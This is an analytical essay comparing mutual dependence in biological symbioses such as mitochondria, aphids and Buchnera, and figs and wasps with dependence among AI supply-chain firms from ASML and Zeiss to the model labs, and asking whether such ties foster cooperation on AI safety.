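# Mutual dependence in the AI supply chain and cooperation on safety

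## Egalitarian mergers in biology and the firms of the AI supply chain

The AI supply chain is the network of firms whose products are used to build and run artificial intelligence. It includes makers of chipmaking machines, chip factories, chip designers, memory makers, cloud providers and the laboratories that train AI models. Few of these firms could do another's work, and some could not operate without a supplier they neither own nor control. Evolutionary biology also has well-studied cases of dependence between unlike partners. The mitochondrion, the part of a cell that releases energy from food, descends from a bacterium that once lived on its own, but it can no longer survive outside its host cell. The bacterium and its host each supplied something the other lacked, and they eventually became one organism.

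The biology helps to state precisely the question of whether firms that cannot do without each other also drift towards lasting cooperation on safety. It is not evidence about the answer, because the history of a bacterium does not make it more or less likely that a chip designer will back a safety rule.

### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

In biology, a major evolutionary transition occurs when organisms that used to live independently form a group and the group becomes a new kind of individual. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes an individual as a stable, physically distinct entity whose parts depend on one another, act together towards common reproductive goals and have little conflict among themselves. The standard examples are the many-celled body, the insect society with a worker caste, and the cell with a nucleus, which arose when one simple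 cell engulfed another.

Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, consider such a transition complete when the former individuals can reproduce only as parts of the whole and natural selection acts on the whole instead of on each part. Many associations never reach this stage, often because the partners separate and find new ones in each generation, which leaves no joint lineage for selection to act on. Each partner then does best by serving its own reproduction, which creates conflicts of interest. In vertical transmission, by contrast, a symbiont (an organism living in or on a host) passes from the host to its offspring, so the two reproduce together.

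In 1997, the evolutionary biologist David Queller sorted these transitions into two kinds, in a table he reproduces in his lecture slides *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*. A fraternal transition joins similar, related units, such as cells in a body or insects in a colony. An egalitarian transition joins different, unrelated units that each keep their own line of reproduction. His examples of egalitarian transitions are the nucleus and organelles of a cell, the genes on a chromosome, and sex.

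The table lists the consequences of that difference. Cells of one tissue, or workers in a colony, can stand in for one another, but a nucleus and a mitochondrion cannot. In a fraternal group some members give up breeding, as worker bees largely do while the queen lays the eggs, whereas in an egalitarian union both partners keep reproducing. "Egalitarian" refers only to this shared reproduction. The partners may be unequal in size or power, which matters when the term is applied to companies.

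Queller also separates the two kinds by the initial benefit of joining. Like units gain economies of scale, because a larger group does the same thing more efficiently or more safely, while unlike units gain a division of labour. *Evolutionary Connectionism* attributes the start of egalitarian transitions to complementary functions, meaning abilities that differ between the partners and are worth more together than apart. It adds that reproduction must then change so that lineages once inherited separately are passed on together.

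The row on conflict matters most for what follows. Any group can fail if its members gain by exploiting one another, and among relatives kinship holds this in check. In the condition that Queller derives, selection favours a costly act of help when

−c + br > 0,

where c is the cost to the helper's reproduction, b the benefit to the recipient's, and r the relatedness between them. For a honeybee r is ½ with a daughter and ¾ with a full sister. Between a bacterium and its host r is zero. The benefit term vanishes, and help can spread only if it somehow repays the helper. Queller's answer for egalitarian transitions is mutual dependence: a partner that needs the other alive loses by damaging it.

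The last row concerns how the whole grows more complex. A fraternal group starts with identical parts and has to make them different during development, which Queller calls epigenesis, while an egalitarian union combines parts that already differ, through symbiosis.

### From the lithography machine to the model

The AI industry also brings together organisations that already differ. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) explains the chain's existence in terms close to Queller's, though without the biology. Specialisation makes organisations more efficient but also dependent on one another. The paper treats the chain as a network in which one firm is upstream of another if it provides inputs for the other's AI work, and it identifies 37,472 links among 4,520 organisations from about 13,000 public documents. The map is densest around the large model developers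 because the search began with 36 of them, and it omits private contracts. It therefore shows who deals with whom better than it shows what either side would lose by stopping. Judging those losses requires counting the alternatives at each layer, or stage, of the chain.

Lithography, the printing of microscopic circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers, is the furthest upstream of the layers considered here. The most advanced chips need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells these machines. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and warned that it could not keep up with AI demand, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). Nordqvist reports that the company expects its planned capacity to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (*ASML weighs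 more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026).

Lithography machines are useless without other equipment on the production line to deposit, etch, clean and inspect. The main suppliers of that equipment are Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, calls these firms "complementary rather than interchangeable" because if one essential class of machine is missing, having the others does not help.

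A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the business. The research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC's market share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, Newtalk, 2026). These figures cover older kinds of chips as well as new ones, so they are only a rough guide to AI processors. For the most advanced chips, designers have two possible alternatives to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and Intel is still trying to build its business with outside customers. TSMC also packages chips, joining processor and memory closely enough for data to move between them at high speed. Its packaging method is particularly important for AI hardware.

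Most chip designers own no factories. They design the processor and write the software that programmers use to run it, and they rely on specialised design programs from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts the market leader Nvidia's share at about three-fifths of AI computing power and names AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei as its competitors. Customers have begun to use these alternatives. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter from late October, noted that OpenAI planned to buy Google's chips, that the cloud company Oracle would rent them out, and that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments involved them. AMD was winning customers even before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the autumn, and The Information, in *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*, expected his departure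 to reinforce the shift. Switching is still slow. Marciniak points out that a customer may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers even when the new chip itself is adequate.

An AI processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of this memory, and Nvidia buys from all three.

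Cloud providers put the finished machines into data centres and rent out computing time. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest worldwide. Oracle runs large AI clusters, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have substantial businesses in China and other parts of Asia. A model developer can move between clouds or use several at once, but the clouds all draw on much the same limited supply of processors. The big clouds decide how to split those processors between their own services and their customers.

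The last layer described here is the model labs, which turn computing power and data into AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead as of late 2026. This layer has the most substitutes. Meta, Mistral and several Chinese developers also offer general-purpose models, and a business that dislikes one lab's terms can usually find another lab or run a downloadable model itself.

So the number of alternatives increases downstream, though not smoothly. Counting suppliers also overstates the buyer's bargaining position when factories are full and machine makers cannot meet their orders, because a rival supplier may then have nothing to sell. A firm's bargaining position depends on its outside option, which is what it would earn if it broke off with its present partner. During a shortage, that option can be poor even in a layer with several suppliers.

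### What corresponds to what

No published work appears to compare egalitarian transitions with the chain from lithography to AI models. The table below is new, and it is no more reliable than its individual rows. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory of transitions to the evolution of human cooperation. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) comes closer, with a table that matches a gene or cell to a person or firm, networks of regulatory genes to rules and laws, and genetic replication to learning and social transmission. However, it focuses on selection at several levels at once and on how to govern AI agents that work inside companies, rather than on the relationship between a chip designer and the factory that makes its chips.

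| In an egalitarian transition | Among the firms | Where the likeness gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike, unrelated partners | Firms in different layers, such as a chip designer and a foundry | One firm can sit in several layers: Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models |
| Complementary functions | Printing, manufacture, design, memory, computing, model training | A firm with enough money can learn its partner's trade |
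| Obligate dependence: a partner cannot survive without the other | A firm cannot operate without a given supplier or customer | Firms often need a layer and can do without any one member of it |
| Shared fate | Sales, investments and shareholdings that rise and fall together | Each firm has other customers and can prosper while its partner fails |
| Vertical transmission | Contracts and joint investments that outlast one generation of product | Firms have no offspring, and contracts expire |
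| Mutual dependence controls conflict | Each side would lose by breaking off | Courts, regulators and reputation control conflict too |
| Partners become one organism | Integration: common ownership or binding long-term ties | Managers choose it, regulators can block it, and owners can undo it |

The analogy is weakest in the row on vertical transmission. In biology, cooperation builds up because pairs of lineages that are passed on together and do well leave more descendants. Companies have at best a loose equivalent. Their managers can plan ahead, however, which can either help or undermine cooperation. Two firms can quickly commit themselves to each other, but a firm can also spend years preparing to replace a partner on which it still depends completely.

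The row on conflict also needs care, because dependence restrains both sides only if both are dependent. Lopsided dependence gives one side power over the other. Cen and colleagues list power first among the things dependencies create. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who heard TSMC asserting its bargaining power more and more explicitly in its October earnings call. The most severe form of the problem is hold-up, in which a firm reopens the terms after its partner has made an investment of little use elsewhere. Marciniak describes the chain as a whole as "asymmetric interdependence", which seems about right. Even TSMC depends on a customer, since it uses Nvidia's software to simulate its manufacturing and detect defects (林, 2026, *台灣AI供應鏈雙重依賴*).

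The relationship between rival labs is important but does not fit in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic are like units, exchangeable for many of their customers, but they are not kin in any sense that would make one gain from the other's success, and neither needs the other to operate. They therefore lack both of Queller's restraints on conflict, kinship and mutual dependence, even though rivals in the same layer have the most reason to pressure each other into releasing models early. If dependence slows that race at all, it must act through the suppliers and customers the rivals share.

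### What counts as cooperation on safety

Firms in the chain cooperate constantly. They reserve factory capacity for each other, adapt their products to fit and share engineers. None of that is cooperation on safety, a term that here covers four kinds of conduct:

- sharing information about threats, such as attacks on a network, weaknesses in software or attempts to misuse a model;
- testing, which includes giving a partner or an outside evaluator the access needed to look for dangerous behaviour before release;
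- accepting limits on sales or use, as when a supplier turns away a buyer or a lab forbids some applications of its model;
- supporting a delay in training or releasing more capable systems, by joining it or by backing a rule that would impose it.

Acts of cooperation on safety differ greatly in how much a firm must give up. A warning about a hacking campaign takes a few hours of staff time and may protect the sender's own business. With a delay, a lab can lose its lead and its suppliers can lose many orders. Conduct counts as cooperation on safety only if it also lowers a risk to people other than the partners, so two firms that cooperate to lobby against a safety law do not qualify.

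The biological comparison is most likely to mislead when applied to safety externalities, which are harms from AI that fall on people outside the firms that profit from it. Mutual dependence restrains partners from harming each other, but it does not protect anyone else. For example, aphids live in close union with bacteria that supply part of their nutrition, but this does not benefit the plants they feed on.

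A condition similar to Queller's can describe when a firm would adopt a safety measure. Suppose the measure costs the firm c, is worth b to its partner and spares outsiders a harm of e. Let s stand for shared fate, the fraction of the partner's gain or loss that comes back to the firm. On commercial grounds alone, the firm adopts the measure when sb > c. Closer ties raise s but don't give the firm a reason to count e. Law, customers or fear of scandal may do so, but those pressures are separate from the firm's dependence on its partner. Responsibility is also hard to assign in such a chain because, as Cen and colleagues observe, liability becomes fragmented when many organisations jointly produce a system.

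The sign of b matters even more than the size of s. For threat information, b is usually positive, because a chip designer is better off if its largest customer avoids a break-in. For a delay, b may well be negative, because a lab that trains fewer models buys fewer chips. A supplier that depends heavily on the lab's success then has more reason to oppose the delay than one with little at stake. If this reasoning is correct, mutually dependent firms should tend to cooperate on security when it takes little effort and resist anything that slows sales. This is a guess from simple premises, and firms also act on conviction, politics and fear, so each case has to be examined separately, using the same five questions.

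1. Are the functions complementary? Each firm should supply something the other lacks. Overlap weakens the case, and it is common in this industry, where a cloud provider may rent computers to a lab while selling a competing model of its own.

2. Is the dependence mutual? The way to find out is to compare outside options. If one firm could replace its partner at moderate cost, its dependence is facultative: it gains from the tie but can do without it. The other firm may still be unable to leave, and is then exposed to hold-up.

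3. Is the dependence on one partner or on a layer? A lab needs advanced processors, which is not the same as needing Nvidia. The answer can also change further upstream. Marciniak warns that adding a second chip designer achieves little if both designers rely on the same foundry.

4. Do the firms share a fate? Large purchases, joint investments and shareholdings can all tie one firm's results to another's. The test is what happens to each when the other does badly, and a supplier with a queue of waiting customers may lose very little.

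5. Did any of this change conduct on safety? An answer needs an identifiable act from the list above, together with some reason to think that the firm would have acted differently without the tie. Firms share warnings with companies they barely deal with, and they obey export laws whoever their partners are. A case can earn a clear yes to the other four questions and still offer nothing here.

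## When biological dependence leads to merger: mitochondria, aphid bacteria and fig wasps

Complementary functions are common in nature, but mergers are rare. Bees and flowers trade pollination for food, and clover shelters soil bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into a nutrient, yet these partners remain separate organisms. The bacterial ancestor of mitochondria also had something to trade, but it became part of another cell. Comparing partnerships that ended in merger with others in which equally dependent partners stayed separate can help show what made the difference.

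### The mitochondrion

The two cells that merged came from different branches of life. The host was an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium but has a long separate history. The guest was an alphaproteobacterium, a member of a large and varied class of bacteria. Venkatraman, Lipp and Budin (2025) report in *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition* that the idea of this merger was controversial until biologists compared the DNA that mitochondria still carry with that of living bacteria and found that the two were clearly related.

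What the partners exchanged is less certain. *Bacteria–organelle communication in physiology and disease* describes two accounts. In the biologist Lynn Margulis's account, the host could not use oxygen and was harmed by it, while the bacterium consumed oxygen and released energy in doing so. In the hydrogen hypothesis, the host lived on hydrogen that the bacterium gave off. The host presumably provided food and shelter in return. Both accounts start from complementary functions but differ on which ones.

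Biologists also disagree about how complex the host was when the bacterium arrived. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) used a molecular clock, which converts genetic differences into time, to date gene duplications in 135 gene families. About 85% of the duplicates on the archaeal side were established before the bacterium moved in. On this evidence, the host already had an internal skeleton, membrane compartments and a nucleus, and the partnership was under way by about 2.2 billion years ago. Biologists have found no eukaryote, or cell with a nucleus, whose ancestors never had mitochondria, and for this reason *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* gives weight to the opposite order, in which the mitochondrion set off the growth in complexity. In either case, the ancestors of both partners once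 survived without each other, so their mutual dependence must have developed after they joined.

It developed through the loss and transfer of genes. Inside the host, the bacterium no longer needed many of the genes that free-living cells use, so mutations could destroy them without doing harm. Copies of other genes ended up in the host's nucleus. A nuclear copy was of little use to the bacterium at first, because the host made the protein outside the bacterium's membranes, and bacteria can export proteins but generally can't import them. Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024), in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, describe the import system that evolved. Most of the proteins carry a tag at one end. Receptors on the mitochondrion's surface bind to the tag, and channels through the outer and inner membranes let the protein in. Once a protein could be imported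 this way, the bacterium no longer needed its own copy of the gene, which could then decay.

Venkatraman and colleagues report that a mitochondrion now contains more than 1,000 different proteins and that its own DNA encodes about 1% of them. Genes in the nucleus encode the rest. According to Sørensen and colleagues, most biologists regard protein import as the boundary between an endosymbiont, which is an organism that lives inside another's cells or body, and an organelle, which is a part of the cell.

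The merger did not remove every conflict. When egg and sperm fuse, each could bring its own mitochondria, and the two lineages would then compete within the offspring. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* identifies inheritance from only one parent as the arrangement that controlled this conflict. Some hosts have evolved to live without mitochondria, but no known mitochondrion has gone back to living alone. Some eukaryotes that live without oxygen have reduced their mitochondria to remnants, and one group, the oxymonads, lacks even those, according to *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria*.

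### Aphids and *Buchnera*

Aphids feed on plant sap, which contains plenty of sugar but too little of the essential amino acids, the building blocks of protein that animals cannot make. The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives in special cells inside the aphid, supplies the missing amino acids. *The boom and bust of the aphid's essential amino acid metabolism* (Pers and Hansen, 2021) lists essential amino acids and vitamins among the bacterium's products.

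The aphid also supplies *Buchnera* with non-essential amino acids. *Buchnera* has lost most of the genes for making these but has kept the genes for making most essential ones. The two make some essential amino acids together, with *Buchnera* building the carbon skeletons and aphid enzymes adding nitrogen that the insect's cells have recovered from waste ammonia. *Insect—Symbiont Gene Expression in the Midgut Bacteriocytes of a Blood-Sucking Parasite* suggests that hosts carry out these last steps because it gives them control over the finished product.

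An aphid cannot reproduce without *Buchnera*, and *Buchnera* cannot live outside an aphid (*Further evidence that mechanisms of host/symbiont integration are dissimilar*). Their reproduction is also joined, because the bacteria pass from the mother to her young through the ovary. Some simple bookkeeping shows how much this changes. Let W be the number of an aphid's offspring that survive, v the fraction of them that receive their mother's bacteria, and h the number of unrelated aphids that the bacteria reach by other routes. The number of new hosts that the bacteria gain in a generation is then

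vW + h.

For *Buchnera*, v is close to 1 and h is close to 0, so the total is almost equal to W. A strain that multiplied at the expense of its aphid's young would therefore have fewer descendants itself. If v were 0, the host's offspring would drop out of the sum, and the bacteria would gain from the host's health only to the extent that it helped them reach other hosts.

Over more than 100 million years, this arrangement has produced something close to a single organism, though by a different route from the mitochondrion's. Sørensen and colleagues report that no working gene has moved from *Buchnera* to the pea aphid's chromosomes. A dozen of the aphid's genes come from other species of bacteria. Researchers have found a protein made from one of these genes inside *Buchnera*, but no sign that it imports proteins on a large scale. Wilmsen and Kost nevertheless count the aphid and *Buchnera*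 as a completed transition, since the two form one working body and one line of descent. A standard check is to compare the family trees of the hosts and the bacteria, which match if the partners have always been passed down together, as they do here. Gene transfer to the nucleus therefore seems to be a way to tighten a merger, but not a requirement for one.

### A nitrogen-fixing organelle

All living things need nitrogen, but only some bacteria and archaea can fix it, or convert the gas in the air into a form cells can use. In 1998 the marine scientist Jonathan Zehr found DNA from an unknown nitrogen-fixing bacterium in Pacific seawater. Biologists later found the bacterium, which they call UCYN-A, living inside a single-celled alga, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*. The bacterium gives the alga nitrogen and receives carbon compounds in return. Biologists classed it as an endosymbiont for years.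 In *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024), Coale, Loconte and colleagues argued that it had become an organelle, which they named the nitroplast.

The team had two main lines of evidence. X-ray images of the alga at different stages of its life showed the nitroplast dividing in step with the cell's other organelles, so that each daughter cell received one. An analysis of the nitroplast's proteins showed that the alga makes many of them. The Advanced Light Source, the research facility where the team took the images, says the alga supplies about half of the proteins the nitroplast needs. Sørensen and colleagues count more than 350 imported proteins, many of which replace functions the bacterium has lost. About 62% carry a distinctive tag that probably directs them to the nitroplast, much as similar tags direct proteins to the mitochondrion. The bacterium has lost the genes for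 photosynthesis but keeps a full set for fixing nitrogen.

Other biologists have largely accepted the argument. Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek (2026), in *Living together*, treat the nitroplast as a genuine organelle and as the fourth independent case in which a eukaryote gained a new function this way, after the mitochondrion and two separate origins of photosynthetic organelles. But *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis* calls it "organelle-like" instead and points out that no genes appear to have moved from the bacterium to the alga's nucleus. The nitroplast meets the usual tests of protein import and coordinated division, but the alga can lose it in the laboratory when the water contains enough nitrogen compounds. Attempts to grow the bacterium by itself, by contrast, had failed when *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (=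 Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont* appeared.

Nitrogen fixation is an especially good test of whether complementarity is enough, because bacteria supply the same service to several kinds of host. Clover and other legumes take up their bacteria from the soil and can live without them where nitrogen is plentiful. Certain diatoms, another group of single-celled algae, inherit their bacteria but are much less integrated with them than the nitroplast's alga is with the nitroplast. One search for host proteins in a diatom symbiont found only six, and it is unclear whether these cross the bacterial membranes. The partners trade much the same things in all three cases, but the outcomes differ widely.

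Dependence can vary even within one pair of species. Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, combined strains of the single-celled, animal-like organism *Paramecium bursaria* with strains of the green alga that lives inside it. The partners could do without each other in some pairings but not in others.

### How loss creates dependence

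Dependence can arise when one partner stops doing something that the other already does, even if neither gets better at anything. *The origins of microbial adaptations* (Bapteste, 2014) gives an example from the open sea, where sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide, which damages cells. A minority of microbes carry a gene, *katG*, for an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, and they clean the surrounding water as a side effect. The abundant bacterium *Prochlorococcus* has lost this gene and thrives because its neighbours still have it.

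Biologists call this the Black Queen hypothesis, after the queen of spades, the card players try to avoid in the game Hearts. While the water is dangerous, a cell that loses the gene dies. Once enough neighbours keep the water clean, such a cell survives and saves the energy and materials needed to make the enzyme, so its descendants spread until the whole population lacks the gene and cannot live without the neighbours. *Prochlorococcus* became dependent in this way without forming a partnership with any particular cell.

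The process is harder to reverse inside a host. A free-living microbe can sometimes pick up a lost gene from another microbe, but a bacterium shut inside insect cells has little contact with foreign DNA. Only a small number of bacteria pass to each young insect, so a damaged gene can also spread through the whole bacterial population by chance. Sørensen and colleagues describe the result as an "evolutionary rabbit hole", in which the host comes to rely on a deteriorating symbiont and has to make up for more and more of what the symbiont loses. Some inherited symbionts have 200 protein-coding genes or fewer.

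*Nardonella*, a bacterium that lives in weevils, is close to this limit. Almost all it still does for its host is make tyrosine, an amino acid the weevil needs for its hard outer covering. It lacks the gene for the last step, so the weevil's own enzymes complete it. This extreme dependence did not make *Nardonella*'s position secure, because some of its hosts could change partners while it could not. About 20 million years ago, a different bacterium replaced it in the ancestors of today's cereal weevils.

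Loss also complicates the claim that partners must have complementary specialisations before they can merge. They must differ in some way at the start, or neither gains from the association, but much of the specialisation seen in an old partnership developed as a result of the association. The ancestor of *Buchnera* could presumably make both kinds of amino acid, and it became a specialist by losing the ability to make one kind. The four organelles that Karnkowska and colleagues list all gave their hosts a new function. This fits the claim that an initial difference is necessary but cannot prove it, because the organelles were listed for supplying a new function.

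### What predicts a host's dependence

Individual cases can illustrate almost any theory of symbiosis, so a comparison across many species is more informative. Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, gathered published experiments in which researchers had removed a beneficial bacterium from its host. Their data covered 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, including insects, plants, fungi, molluscs and worms, with 378 measurements from 84 studies. They defined dependence as the percentage fall in the host's fitness without its symbiont:

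dependence = 100 × (fitness with symbiont − fitness without) ÷ fitness with symbiont.

Depending on the experiment, fitness meant the number of offspring, survival, body size, speed of development or resistance to disease. The team used statistical models that account for how closely the species are related, because results from similar species, such as several aphids, are not independent evidence.

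Removing a symbiont that hosts inherit from their parents reduced host fitness by 52% on average, compared with 21% for symbionts that hosts acquire from their surroundings or from unrelated individuals. Losing a symbiont that supplied nutrients reduced fitness by 43%, compared with 28% for one that provided defence. Hosts depended most on bacteria that were both inherited and nutritional, whose loss reduced fitness by 61%, compared with only 19% for nutritional bacteria that were not inherited. One possible reason that nutrition creates more dependence than defence is that an animal needs vitamins in every generation but may go for long periods without meeting a particular parasite.

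Hosts did not depend significantly more on bacteria that live inside their cells than on bacteria that live elsewhere in the body, such as the gut. Among the 54 partnerships of known age, hosts in older partnerships were no more dependent than those in younger ones, so time alone does not seem to increase dependence.

The main result is less certain than it appears from the averages. After correction for family relationships among the bacteria, the estimated difference between inherited and acquired symbionts was about 37 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from 68 points in the expected direction to 8 points in the other. Because it included zero, the result did not meet the team's standard for significance. A reanalysis that reclassified two bacteria that may come from both parents did meet the standard, with an estimate of 27 points. The comparison of functions is also limited, because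 the published plot shows only seven defensive symbioses.

Fisher and colleagues also say that a correlation across species does not establish a cause. Natural selection favors reliable inheritance of a bacterium that hosts already depend on, so dependence may partly cause inheritance.

Inheritance may also matter partly because it makes the bacteria within one host close relatives. The models in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* suggest that this is its main effect. Unrelated strains in the same host can each gain by growing faster than the others, even if the host suffers. A population founded by a few bacteria from the mother contains hardly any such rivals. A host that acquires its symbionts from outside can get much the same benefit if only a few cells enter.

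### Partners that never merge

Figs and fig wasps cannot reproduce without each other, yet they remain separate organisms. A fig is a hollow structure lined with tiny flowers. A female wasp crawls in through a narrow opening, pollinates the flowers, lays eggs in some of them and usually dies there. Her young feed and mature inside the flowers that received eggs. The new females mate, collect pollen and fly to another fig. The tree has no other pollinator, and the wasp has nowhere else to raise its young. The partnership has lasted for tens of millions of years.

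Figs and their wasps still reproduce separately. Birds, bats and other animals scatter the fig's seeds, which carry no wasps, and the young wasps fly to trees that are usually not the offspring of the one they grew up in. The wasp's v in the sum vW + h is zero. A wasp's descendants need fig trees somewhere, but the seeds of the tree that raised it make almost no difference to them. A flower that feeds a wasp larva does not produce a seed, so the partners compete over the flowers even though neither species could survive without the other.

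The giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila*, which lives around hot springs on the ocean floor, is another exception to the usual pattern. Fisher and colleagues note that it relies completely on bacteria for food yet takes them up from its environment in each generation. Its bacteria can survive outside it, so the dependence is one-sided and the worm is a weaker test than the fig. The opposite exception is *Regiella*, a defensive bacterium that aphids pass reliably to their young but can lose without noticeable cost, which shows that inheritance alone does not create dependence.

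Figs and wasps show that partners can have complementary functions and depend on each other completely without merging. Separate reproduction may not be the only obstacle, because some functions are valuable only if the partner stays separate. The wasp travels between trees, which it could not do if it became part of one. Independence can have other advantages. *Thiotrophic bacterial symbiont induces polyphenism in giant ciliate host Zoothamnium niveum* describes some hosts that benefit from not becoming irreversibly dependent, since a symbiont that helps in one environment may be useless in another.

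Beyond complementarity, the condition for merger with the best support is shared reproduction. It gives both partners a stake in the same offspring and keeps them together long enough for one to lose abilities that the other has. Wilmsen and Kost also distinguish by inheritance, separating partners that work as one body but inherit separately from those that form a single lineage. They cite proposals that strict vertical transmission is essential for forming a single lineage. Three other conditions help: a need that recurs in every generation, few competing strains within a host, and losses that neither side can reverse.

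### What could stand for reproduction in a firm

A firm has no offspring, but it can reinvest its profits and grow, build a second factory that copies the first, and pass on its methods through former employees who start their own companies. For a partnership between two firms, the nearest equivalent to reproduction is probably the change from one product generation to the next, because that is when the partners can most easily separate. A chip designer that chooses a manufacturer again for each new chip is like the tubeworm, which may depend completely on its bacteria but acquires them anew each generation. A designer and a manufacturer that have committed to working together on several future generations are closer to the aphid and *Buchnera*.

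The sum vW + h can be adapted to firms if W is the earnings from the partners' next joint product, v is the fraction that goes to one of the firms, and h is what that firm expects to earn from everyone else. A supplier with many other customers has a large h compared with vW. Common ownership does most to align the partners' interests, because the same shareholders receive the earnings of both. Even so, firms can undo their dependence in ways that *Buchnera* cannot. Owners can sell a division, and a firm can hire people to rebuild a skill it gave up, as the cloud companies that design their own chips have done.

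Natural selection also needs a population to act on. *Evolutionary Connectionism* makes this point about ecosystems, whose species may depend on one another in elaborate ways. Selection could act on whole ecosystems only if there were many of them, with differences that they passed on. There is no such population of AI supply chains, so selection cannot favor the more cooperative ones.

A more basic objection is that human organisations do not meet the definition of a transition, because their members never lose the ability to reproduce independently. People have children whether or not they work for a firm, and firms can start, grow and close without their partners doing the same.

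*Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) makes the best-developed case on the other side, though it concerns whole societies. It compares the largest political unit of each period over the past 12,000 years and finds three trends that also occur in known transitions. Size rose about ten-million-fold, from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Specialisation increased from between two and four roles in hunter-gatherer bands to the 5,412 occupations on one American list. From the first Mesopotamian cities onwards, small groups could hardly leave and survive entirely on their own, a condition Carmel calls inseparability. Carmel concludes that human society may be undergoing a transition through culture and technology, and offers this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

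Carmel also reports two objections. In biological transitions, members first specialise into those that breed and those that do not, and no such division has appeared even in societies of a billion people. A person can also belong to a nation, a church and an employer at once, with conflicting loyalties, whereas a cell belongs to one body. Carmel answers the first objection by drawing on the biologist Eva Jablonka's argument that societies can change through their members' behaviour, without some people dying out and others multiplying. This reasonably explains how societies become more complex, but if reproduction is no longer required, the word "transition" covers much more than it does in biology.

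The three trends are also not enough to identify a merger. Figs and their wasps are specialised and inseparable, but they do not reproduce jointly. Two firms that cannot operate without each other, but renew their contracts separately and serve other customers, resemble a fig and its wasp more than a cell and its mitochondrion. Continuing disputes over how to divide the gains would be normal between them, even if neither could leave.

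## ASML, Zeiss and the chipmakers that paid for extreme ultraviolet lithography

ASML's relationship with the German optics company Zeiss is probably the closest industrial match to the mutual dependence of a fig and its wasp. ASML cannot build its machines without Zeiss's mirrors, and only ASML makes machines that can use the most advanced of them. The leading chipmakers depend on the finished machines. Over the past 15 years, these firms have formed ties, some much longer-lasting than others, through prepaid research, minority shareholdings and, in one case, an outright purchase.

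### One maker and one source of mirrors

A lithography machine lights up a patterned plate called a mask, and its optics shrink the image and project it onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The finest line it can print has a width of roughly

k × λ ÷ NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather) and k depends on the manufacturing process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. The best machines of the previous generation use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Their aperture of 1.35 gives lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres. The standard EUV machine, with an aperture of 0.33, can print lines of about 12 nanometres, and the newest type, called High NA, has an aperture of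 0.55 and gets down to about 7.

To make this light, the machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a hot, electrically charged gas that emits extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where older machines use lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects about 70% of the light at best, so after ten reflections less than 3% is left (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). A small flaw in a mirror also distorts the pattern on the wafer, so Zeiss has to keep errors in the mirrors' shape to a small fraction of a nanometre.

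In the risk factors of its annual report, ASML (2025) names Zeiss's semiconductor unit, Carl Zeiss SMT, as its only supplier of optics, under an exclusive arrangement. Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can make. If Zeiss ended the relationship or could not make optics for a long period, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". ASML could pay another company to make the optics, but that company would need years to learn how.

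ASML is about as hard to replace as Zeiss. Suppliers provide roughly 80% of the materials in its systems, according to ASML's *2025 Annual Report*, and ASML's main contribution is knowing how to make the parts work together. Nikon and Canon still sell older kinds of lithography machine, but neither brought an EUV machine to market, so Carl Zeiss SMT has only one possible buyer for its EUV mirrors. ASML and Carl Zeiss SMT therefore need each other to survive. The wider Zeiss group also makes microscopes, medical equipment and spectacle lenses, and would presumably survive losing ASML's business.

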